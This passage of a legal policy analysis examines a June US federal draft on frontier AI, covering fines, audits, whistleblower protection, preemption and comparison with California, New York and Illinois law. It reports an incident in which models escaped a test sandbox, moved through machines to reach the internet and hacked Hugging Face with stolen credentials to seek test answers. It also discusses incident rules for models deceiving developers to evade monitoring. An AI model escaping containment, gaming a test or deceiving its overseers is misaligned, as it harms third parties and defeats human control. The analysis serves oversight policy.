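The draft is also unclear about when some violations end. Failing to publish a framework plainly continues until the developer publishes one, and an incident report filed 16 days late would cost at most $16 million. But a developer might release a model before finishing the safety tests its framework promises. If that violation continues until the developer finishes the tests or withdraws the model, the fine grows every day. If it ends on the day of release, the fine is at most $1 million, which would be small compared with the value of beating a competitor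 to market.

### Which breaches of the audit rules carry a fine?

Section 112 sets the same maximum fine and the same daily count, but large developers can be fined only for the breaches it lists. Injunctions, which are court orders to comply, are available for a breach of any part of the section.

| Conduct by a large developer | Fine under section 112? | Could a court order compliance? |
|---|---|---|
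| Failing to retain a licensed IVO | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing the IVO access | Yes | Yes |
| Failing to file a post-audit report, or to tell the IVO afterward what it has fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Failing to keep audit records for five years | Yes | Yes |
| Misrepresenting or omitting something material in a post-audit report | Yes | Probably, by ordering a correction |
| Failing to get an extra audit that CAISI's director requires | No | Yes |
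| Failing to respond to an IVO's supplemental report | No | Yes |
| Refusing to give the director the unredacted audit report | No | Yes |
| Ignoring an auditor's recommendation | No | No, because the draft does not require developers to follow it |

Some of these gaps look accidental. The director might order an extra audit after a theft of model weights, and an IVO would file a supplemental report when it found that a model had become more dangerous. Both situations are urgent, but a developer could ignore the order or the report without risking a fine until a court intervened. Adding the missing subsections to the list would fix this.

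An auditor's recommendation could become binding if the developer wrote it into its framework, because section 111 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to make the recommended fix but leave it out of the framework.

The two sections also treat misstatements differently. Section 111 punishes false statements in transparency reports only if the developer makes them knowingly. Section 112 has no such condition for post-audit reports, so a developer could owe a fine for an honest but important mistake. An auditor that knowingly misrepresents something in its own report would violate section 112 and could lose its license, but the section sets no fine for auditors.

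### Who could sue?

The US Attorney General could sue under both sections for fines and injunctions. A state attorney general could do the same after opting in to receive the reports under the relevant section. No state could enforce either section until Commerce and CAISI wrote the opt-in rules, and the draft sets no deadline for writing them.

A state would have to send the Attorney General and the director a notice and a copy of its complaint before suing, or at the same time if advance notice was not feasible. The Attorney General could then join the case, argue any issue in it and appeal.

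A federal lawsuit could also pause or block a state's case over the same violation. Suppose Massachusetts sues a developer in March for failing to report an incident and for publishing a false transparency report. If the U.S. Attorney General sues in May over the failure to report, the court would have to pause that part of the Massachusetts case, but the part about the false report could continue. If a court later dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, Massachusetts could resume the paused part. If the U.S. Attorney General sued first, no state could sue the same developer over the same violation while the federal case was pending.

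These rules keep a company from having to fight the same case against state and federal lawyers at once. They also let an administration that dislikes AI regulation stop a state's case by filing its own and pursuing it slowly. A lenient federal settlement might end the state's case permanently if a court treated the settlement as a binding resolution.

The draft has no similar rule for conflicts between states. It does not require a state to show that a violation affected its residents, so several attorneys general could sue over one missed report. The $1 million limit applies per violation, not per plaintiff, which suggests they could collect only one penalty between them. But the draft does not specify which state would get the money, or whether states could keep it.

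Members of the public could not sue to enforce sections 111 and 112. The draft leaves state common law in place, so someone injured by a model could still bring a claim such as negligence.

### Injunctions and referrals

For the largest companies, an injunction could cost more than a fine. If a developer released a model before finishing the expert testing it had promised in its framework, a court might order it to withdraw the model until it finished. A month without its best model could cost a leading developer far more than $30 million, and a company that defied the order could face further penalties for contempt of court.

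Going to court takes time, however, and the June draft gives no official an emergency power to stop a model without a court order.

Many cases would probably start with the auditors because they would have the best access. Besides the mandatory referrals for imminent catastrophic risk, an IVO may refer any violation of section 112 to the Attorney General and to the states that have opted in. The sentence on optional referrals is garbled. It lets an IVO refer violations "on the Director's own initiative", so an earlier version probably gave this power to the Director.

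Neither kind of referral covers section 111. An IVO that found that a developer had broken its own framework would have to describe the violation in its audit report, and the director could then refer the matter to the Attorney General. States that had opted in would also receive the report and could act on it themselves. An auditor might hesitate to make an optional referral against a client that can hire another auditor six months later.

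### Whom does section 113 protect?

Employees can see problems develop between auditors' periodic visits. Section 113 would forbid employers to fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against workers for reporting an "AI violation". It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors.

The whistleblower section covers practically any business that pays workers, although Trahan's office describes it as applying to AI companies. It has no revenue or computing threshold. A bank employee who reported that the bank's AI lending system broke federal discrimination law would be protected, even if the bank had never trained a model.

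The worker does not have to be right. A reasonable belief that the conduct is an AI violation is enough. Workers could report to:

- a regulatory official or the Attorney General
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- a member or committee of Congress
- their supervisor
- a colleague whom they reasonably believe can investigate or stop the misconduct

The section also protects workers who start, testify in or assist an official investigation. It does not mention journalists or the public.

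Section 113 does not mention IVOs either, although section 112 would require large developers to give auditors access to their personnel. An engineer who told an auditor that the company had faked a safety test might have no protection under section 113, because an IVO is a private organization and its audit is not a government investigation. The engineer would be safer telling CAISI first. Adding IVOs to the list would protect the engineer and make the audits more useful.

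### Where the protections came from

Section 113 is based on H.R. 3460, a House bill that Obernolte had already sponsored. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists it among the bills the June draft incorporates. Obernolte sponsored it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, according to the Office of Sen. Coons (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate version with five co-sponsors from both parties.

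The bill responded to complaints from inside the industry. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect reports of lawbreaking and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

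Besides violations of federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covered any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Section 113 copies most of the bill's procedure and remedies but leaves both of those categories out of its definition of an AI violation.

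### Dangers that break no law

This omission matters because little federal law deals with AI safety. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government would have been reporting a danger, but not necessarily a violation of the law.

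Under the June draft, the employee's protection could depend on the developer's own framework. If the framework promised to isolate models during such tests and the company had not done so, the employee could report a violation of section 111. If it promised only "appropriate" precautions, the employee would have a harder time showing a violation. A vague framework would make it riskier for workers to speak up and harder to prosecute the company.

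Section 113 might close the gap because it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal employees. Those paragraphs cover reports of gross mismanagement and of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They also protect people who refuse an order that would require them to break the law.

If section 113 extends all of this to private workers, an engineer at an AI company could report a lawful but dangerous project and be protected. But the two paragraphs concern federal employees and applicants, so a court could decide that a private engineer's warning is not a disclosure "under" them. The first reading makes the narrow definition of an AI violation almost pointless, while the second gives the added phrase little effect. Engineers should not have to guess whether they are protected before risking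 their careers, and restoring the danger category from the 2025 bill would settle most of the question.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that this wording would require a worker to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, so an employer could point to almost any response as a defense. They recommend protecting reports of the danger itself. They also want to cover violations of state AI laws, which both the 2025 bill and section 113 leave out.

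Unlike sections 111 and 112, section 113 has no expiration date. But if Congress let those two sections lapse, workers could report violations of far fewer federal AI rules.

### From complaint to court

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. Section 113 takes this procedure from the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century, which protects aviation workers.

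1. The worker files a complaint within 90 days of the retaliation.
2. The worker makes an initial case that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. It does not have to be the main reason.
3. The employer can defeat the claim by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.
4. The department has 60 days from the complaint to investigate and issue findings. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the worker, it also issues a preliminary order.
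5. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. The department must issue a final order within 120 days after the hearing ends.

In aviation cases, evidence that an employer acted soon after the report is normally enough to start an investigation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints Under Section 519* (2003). An order to reinstate the worker takes effect immediately, even if the employer objects, but the regulations rule out early reinstatement if the employer shows that the worker is a security risk. If the department adopted the same exception for AI, developers might use it against researchers who had copied confidential files to support their reports.

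If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not delayed it in bad faith, the worker can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. Many contested cases would probably pass the 180-day mark, because the time limits in steps 4 and 5 add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing.

Workers could lose the right to sue long before the deadline for lawsuits. Section 113 allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation or three years after the worker learned the important facts, apparently whichever is later, but no more than ten years after the retaliation. However, the worker must first complain to the Labor Department, so someone who misses the 90-day deadline for that complaint may also lose the right to sue.

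### What a worker could win

A whistleblower who wins their case would get their job back with the same seniority. They would also receive twice their lost pay, with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years would receive $1.2 million in back pay, plus interest.

Whistleblowers' equity is less clearly protected. Much of the pay at leading AI companies is in shares that employees can sell only when the company allows it. Sayidali and colleagues are unsure whether a court would treat taking back those shares as retaliation, and they recommend expressly banning the practice.

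The employer would pay no separate fine for retaliating, because the $1 million penalties apply only to sections 111 and 112. Paying one engineer $1.2 million would hardly deter a company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter. Gitau and colleagues criticize the 2025 bill for also lacking a fine, and propose one of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, which would be at most $400 million for a company that size.

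Section 113 would also prevent employment contracts from waiving a worker's rights under the section or forcing the worker into private arbitration before seeking relief. But a company could still ask employees to sign a sweeping confidentiality agreement, and many would not know that parts of it were unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues point to a better model in financial regulation, where the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company merely for imposing an agreement that silences whistleblowers. One such case in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty.

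Outside evaluators would have less protection than a developer's own employees. Gitau and colleagues note that evaluators often work for a separate organization, which may have an unpaid partnership with the developer. Section 113 would prohibit that organization from firing an evaluator who reported the developer to a regulator, but it would probably not prohibit the developer from cutting off the evaluator's access to its models.

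## How do the duties compare with California and New York law?

The June draft takes most of its frontier provisions from California's SB 53, often sentence by sentence, and New York and Illinois have done much the same. The four texts therefore differ mainly in individual words, but some of those differences are important. For example, if thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the June draft would require the developer to tell the federal government, while none of the three state laws would require it to report the theft.

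### The three state laws

California acted first. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and only the state attorney general can sue for penalties.

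New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it on 19 December and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with one very close to California's. Even the legislative findings match, including the benefits of AI for wildfire forecasting. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules, and the attorney general will bring cases for most violations.

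Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, about a month after the June draft. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

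None of the three laws has an expiration date. Lawyers disagree about how well the laws fit together. Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonized and a national standard in practice. The texts mostly support the second view. A developer could comply with all three by following the strictest version of each rule, though it would still have to file separate paperwork in each state.

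### Who has to comply?

California and New York use the same two main thresholds as the June draft: 10^26 training operations for a frontier model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a large frontier developer. Neither state has the draft's $50 million revenue floor, so in California a start-up that trains a frontier model and earns $20 million a year must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents.

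However, that start-up would not owe a civil penalty under SB 53 for ignoring these duties. SB 53's penalty section covers only large frontier developers, and New York and Illinois copied the limit. The June draft would let the government fine any frontier developer. A company with $200 million in revenue therefore has duties under the state laws but can't be fined for ignoring them, while under the draft it would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The federal revenue floor would exempt the smallest companies from duties that the states would struggle to enforce anyway, although a state attorney general might try to use a more general law against those companies.

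The California and New York laws define affiliates to include companies that control one another "directly or indirectly". The June draft leaves out those words, which makes it more likely that its apparent exemption for directly owned AI units is a drafting error.

The other gap concerns companies that fine-tune someone else's model. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that adds 10^23 operations to another developer's 2 × 10^26 model has not used that much itself, so it probably has no duties. The words "intends to use" also make clear that the law covers a developer while its first frontier model is still in training.

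New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, but the June draft has no such exemption.

### Frameworks and transparency reports

California and New York also require large developers to publish a framework covering ten matters. California's list includes how a developer applies mitigations to the risks it finds. The June draft leaves this item out, which probably explains why it refers to "such mitigation" without having introduced any. The draft's list still has ten items because it splits California's item on thresholds into two.

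The June draft would cover more internal use than California law does. California requires developers to describe how they review risks before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". The draft drops "extensively", so a framework would also have to cover a trial by a team of ten engineers.

New York's law requires slightly more than California's. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each matter, while California's only requires them to describe how they "approach" it. This wording could help New York's attorney general challenge a framework as brief as xAI's.

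All three states require every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, but only large developers have to summarize their risk assessments. The June draft would also make smaller developers report on assessments made under a framework, even though it does not require them to have one. The states expressly let developers put the information in a system card. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

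### Which risks count as catastrophic?

California and New York law count only harm "arising from a single incident". Under the June draft, losses from many small frauds could add up to a catastrophic risk. Under the state laws, they would add up that way only if a court treated the whole series as one incident. The draft is broader here with good reason, because a model can easily repeat a small crime many times.

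For weapons, the test in the state laws is whether a model gives "expert-level assistance", while the test in the June draft is whether its help is publicly available. An unpublished but elementary tip on growing a pathogen could count under the draft but not under the state laws. The reverse might be true of help that gathers scattered published facts and organizes them as an expert would. California excludes information only if it is already available elsewhere in a "substantially similar form", so this help would probably count there, but it is unclear whether it would count under the draft.

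The states also don't count a drop in the value of a company's shares as property damage. The June draft has no such exclusion, and its definition of property includes intangible property. A developer might therefore have to consider whether a cyberattack by its model could reduce a victim's market value by $1 billion.

### Which incidents must developers report?

California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

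- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

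The first three categories require actual harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that thefts and losses of control are reportable if they lead to "injuries or damages". But property damage alone is not enough under the first and third. It could qualify only under the second, which concerns risks of more than $1 billion in damage.

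The fourth category can apply before anyone gets hurt. The states might require a report even if the developer's monitor catches the deception, but the June draft would not. Neither state requires a report of deception during a test designed to produce it.

The harm requirement also undermines the states' 24-hour deadline. Like the June draft, the state laws set this deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under the state laws, a theft of weights is not a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. If a developer learned that thieves were about to use its model against a hospital, these laws would not require it to warn anyone that day unless the theft had already hurt someone or the event fell into another category of critical safety incident.

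When the 24-hour deadline applies, the states let the developer choose a suitable authority to notify, such as a public safety agency. The June draft requires it to report to law enforcement.

### 15 days or 72 hours

For other incidents, California gives developers 15 days from discovery, as the June draft would. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

The later laws also define more clearly when the reporting period starts. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the security team confirms a serious incident on 5 June but the lawyers do not classify it until 12 June, the report would probably be due on 8 June. Under California's law or the June draft, the developer might argue that it had until 27 June.

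New York's deadline is less clear. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident from determining that it has occurred "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has, so a developer could try to use the later date. The office in the Department of Financial Services could issue a rule to settle which date applies.

### One theft under three sets of rules

Suppose thieves copy all the weights of a frontier model on 1 March 2027. The developer has revenue of $2 billion, its security team discovers the theft on 3 March, and nobody is hurt. Assume for comparison that the June draft is in force, CAISI's reporting channel is open and the state laws still apply.

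Under the June draft, the theft is a critical safety incident, and the developer must report it to CAISI by 18 March. If the developer waits until 27 April, the report is 40 days late and the maximum fine is $40 million.

Under California law, the theft is not a critical safety incident because it has not resulted in death or bodily injury, so the developer does not have to report it to Cal OES, however dangerous the model is. New York law does not require a report either, for the same reason, so its shorter 72-hour deadline does not apply.

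SB 53 still gives California's attorney general two possible grounds for a case. The developer's framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, so failing to follow those practices could break the law. The company would also break the law by telling the public that its weights were secure, if that was a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Neither rule would require the company to disclose the theft.

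Now suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital on 10 June, a patient is injured, and the developer learns of the connection on 12 June. Because the theft has now resulted in bodily injury, the developer must report it, more than three months after first learning of the theft. The report is due by 15 June in New York and by 27 June in California, or within 24 hours in both states if more people are in imminent danger.

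A harm requirement keeps down the number of reports, and the June draft's category for failed safeguards would produce too many. But thefts of model weights should be rare, easy to define and useful to know about early, so there is little reason to wait for an injury before requiring a report.

### Risks from internal use

New York and Illinois copied California's rule that large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois a developer needs the government's approval for any schedule other than every three months.

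California and New York law is clearly stronger than the June draft on risk from internal use, which the draft does not expressly require developers to report. However, the state laws require a developer to send summaries only of assessments it has made. The frameworks partly address this gap because they must describe how the developer assesses that risk.

### False statements outside official reports

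The draft by Obernolte and Trahan bans false statements about catastrophic risk only if a developer makes them knowingly in a transparency report. California and New York ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in blog posts, interviews and testimony to a legislature.

Suppose a chief executive says on television that a new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The company's testers have found that it can, but the chief executive has not read their report. The statement would not violate the June draft, but it could violate all three state laws, which do not require proof that the speaker knew it was false. Those laws excuse a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, and making this claim without checking the test results would hardly be reasonable.

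California and New York also ban large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. This makes the state rules much more useful for policing the claims most people hear, since few people read system cards.

### Ownership filings and fees

New York will require a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so it may have no owners to list.

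Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model or other important information changes. Large developers also share the cost of running the program. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing without going to court. It will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

Illinois has nearly the same system, with yearly renewal. California and the June draft have no ownership filings, though the draft would let CAISI charge fees. The filings do little to make a model safer, but the state learns from them which companies consider themselves covered and whom to call in an emergency. Under the June draft, CAISI would have no comparable register and might have trouble identifying a developer that didn't come forward.

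### How large are the state fines?

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The June draft would keep the maximum at $1 million but count each day of a continuing violation separately.

The draft caps the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while the state laws do not provide for daily counting. A 90-day failure to publish a framework could therefore cost up to $90 million under the draft but perhaps only $1 million in California, unless the attorney general persuaded a court to find several violations. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless suggests that the draft may be less stringent, because the state laws do not clearly impose the same daily cap.

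New York and Illinois law can be harsher than the June draft on isolated violations. A developer that made three separate false statements, each a violation that ended the day it occurred, could owe $7 million in either state, but $3 million under the June draft if the statements were in transparency reports.

The June draft also expressly allows injunctions. The penalty sections of the California and New York laws do not mention them, but the states' attorneys general may be able to seek them under other laws.

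### Whistleblowers

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but a salesperson who saw a suppressed test result probably would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking.

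The June draft's whistleblower protections would cover many more people than California's, including contractors and employees in any job. But California protects the people it covers when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It is much less certain that the draft would protect people who make such reports.

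California also requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must update the person who reported a concern every month, and share the reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused of wrongdoing. The June draft has none of these requirements. Without notice, an employee may not know that a federal law protects them, and an anonymous channel can help someone who is not ready to go to the government.

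The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's rules on notice and anonymous reporting, but not its rules on attorney's fees and the burden of proof. It also sets no fine for retaliation, so workers in Illinois would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act for a remedy.

### Illinois's audits

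Large developers in Illinois will have to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor will also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

The June draft would license auditors and have them decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Illinois does neither, so a developer with a vague framework could get a clean report. But Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, whereas the June draft would keep individual reports from the public.

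### Could a federal report satisfy a state?

All three state laws provide for recognizing federal incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, their own. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule would also violate state law.

The June draft's 15-day reporting deadline could satisfy California, although Cal OES might object that the draft does not list deception. Fifteen days would be hard to call equivalent to New York's 72 hours. Illinois also requires the federal law to include equivalent audits, and New York would still require a copy of each federal incident report. These provisions could reduce duplicate reporting without barring states from having their own rules.

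### The duties side by side

| | June draft | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | No | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Main recipient of reports | CAISI | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Minimum revenue for basic duties | Over $50 million | None | None | None |
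| Catastrophic harm must come from a single incident | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft of weights is reportable | Always | If it results in death or injury | If it results in death or injury | If it results in death or injury |
| Deception of the developer is a listed incident | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Internal-use risk | Channel, but no express duty | Summaries every three months or on the developer's schedule | Summaries every three months or on an agreed schedule | Summaries every three months or on an agreed schedule |
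| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Knowing statements in transparency reports | Any material statement | Any material statement | Any material statement |
| Ownership filing | No | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | Twice a year, by a licensed auditor | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
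| Smaller frontier developers can be fined | Yes, above $50 million in revenue | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower notice and anonymous internal channel | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### SB 53 in practice

California does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53. Fortune noted that a watchdog group's February 2026 complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could have become the first test of the law, with possible fines in the millions. But only Attorney General Rob Bonta can decide whether to sue.

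Bonta was building an AI accountability program that month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was also investigating xAI over sexually explicit images that its chatbot Grok had made of people without their consent. That investigation has little to do with the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

The limits of California's law became clear in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages.

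The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

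KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody was killed or injured, there was no catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The last reason is doubtful, because the exclusion applies only to the deception category and only to tests designed to produce deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

OpenAI might therefore have had to report the breakout if the models deceived it to get past its controls and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, so OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not reporting. A spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Under the June draft, OpenAI would very likely have had to report the breakout, both as a loss of control and as a failure of the measures meant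 to contain the models.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, also asked California to strengthen it. In August 2026 the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and called for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the July hack did not trigger any disclosure rule.

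Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them, though he added that the safeguards might be needed anyway. OpenAI had made a similar point about costs when it opposed state rules a year earlier. The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's heaviest duties do now, but it would matter more if California extended them to every frontier developer.

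SB 53 also has not stopped companies from weakening their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED. SB 53, like the June draft, allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes and justifies the change.

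Nobody outside the government can yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. Cal OES must produce yearly anonymized summaries starting on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. By that date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's main definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

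### Where is the June draft stricter?

The June draft would give the government more information than the state laws do. It would cover thefts and escapes even when they hurt nobody, and its auditors would judge whether safeguards are adequate. It would also be much stricter with companies that have between $50 million and $500 million in revenue, because it would allow fines against them. Its daily penalties would make long delays expensive.

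The states do more than the draft to keep developers honest in public. Their bans on false statements cover much more than official reports, and large developers in Illinois will have to publish redacted copies of their audits. The states also require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which could become the most important difference if companies keep their most capable models in-house for longer. California and Illinois give safety staff a clearer right to warn about dangers when no law has been broken. New York and Illinois require incident reports much sooner than the draft does.

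Several comparisons depend on federal rules that do not exist yet. The June draft's framework requirements would be about as strong as California's, but the Commerce Department could make them much stronger by setting risk thresholds and minimum standards for what developers publish. The draft's audits would depend on CAISI's licensing rules, and state attorneys general could not enforce the draft until federal regulations let them opt in.

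New York's law could also become stricter, because the new office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as information about what a developer did after an incident. The law's basic duties start on 1 January 2027 whether or not the office has written any such rules.

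## What would states give up, and for how long?

Section 121 of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would bar states and cities for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. They could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any such model. The ban would cover existing laws, such as California's SB 53, as well as new ones.

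The section has three exceptions:

- general laws, and remedies under state common law (the law that judges develop by deciding cases)
- laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment, including the distribution, offering and use of AI products
- powers that the draft gives to state officials, and state laws that support those powers

A general law applies to AI in the same way as to everything else. A state that bans racial discrimination in lending could still sue a bank whose AI model discriminates. Under the common-law exception, a jury could find a developer negligent for not training its model to refuse a dangerous request, even though the state legislature could not require that training.

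### Where does development end?

The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it. This includes setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. For example, a state could not require a safety test before release, but it could regulate how a company advertises the finished model.

Each new version of a model seems to have its own development period, because the section treats a company that fine-tunes a model as the developer of "that fine-tuned" model. So a state could not regulate the training of version 2 just because version 1 was on the market.

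The section also has its own definition of deployment. Unlike the one in section 101, it does not mention third parties. It requires only that the model be available for "use, copying, or combination with other software".

Suppose a company gives 2,000 employees access to a new model in February and starts selling it in August. Under section 101, the company deploys the model in August, but a state could argue that under section 121 it did so in February, which would leave the state free to regulate the six months of internal use. This is a serious argument because courts often presume that different wording in the same law is deliberate. But in the extreme case, it would mean that development ends as soon as a few engineers can run the model, and the bar would then cover very little testing. A court might avoid that result by reading section 121 as referring to release to customers.

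### The bar covers far more models than the duties do

The federal duties in sections 111 and 112 apply only to developers of frontier models. Section 121 applies to any AI model, which the draft defines as any set of weights calculated by machine learning. That includes a spam filter, a hospital's model for predicting infections, and a model that ranks job applicants.

For example, Section 121 would bar a state from requiring developers to test hiring models for racial bias before selling them, because that requirement specifically regulates testing before deployment. No federal duty in the draft would replace it, since hiring models are usually much too small to be frontier models. The state could still require employers to test the models they use, but employers may not have access to the training data or be able to fix the models.

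The section's stated purpose is to let the federal government set up testing and oversight for AI models. For nearly all models, though, the draft would remove state oversight of development without adding any mandatory federal oversight.

### What does "specifically regulating" mean?

According to Bullock, no existing preemption law uses this phrase, so courts would have little precedent to follow. He considers it narrower than "relating to", which would displace any state law with a connection to AI development, but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on commercial email. "Expressly regulates" covers a state law only if the law's text names the forbidden subject.

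Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban was in effect a command to slaughterhouses. If sales bans were exempt, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in violation of it.

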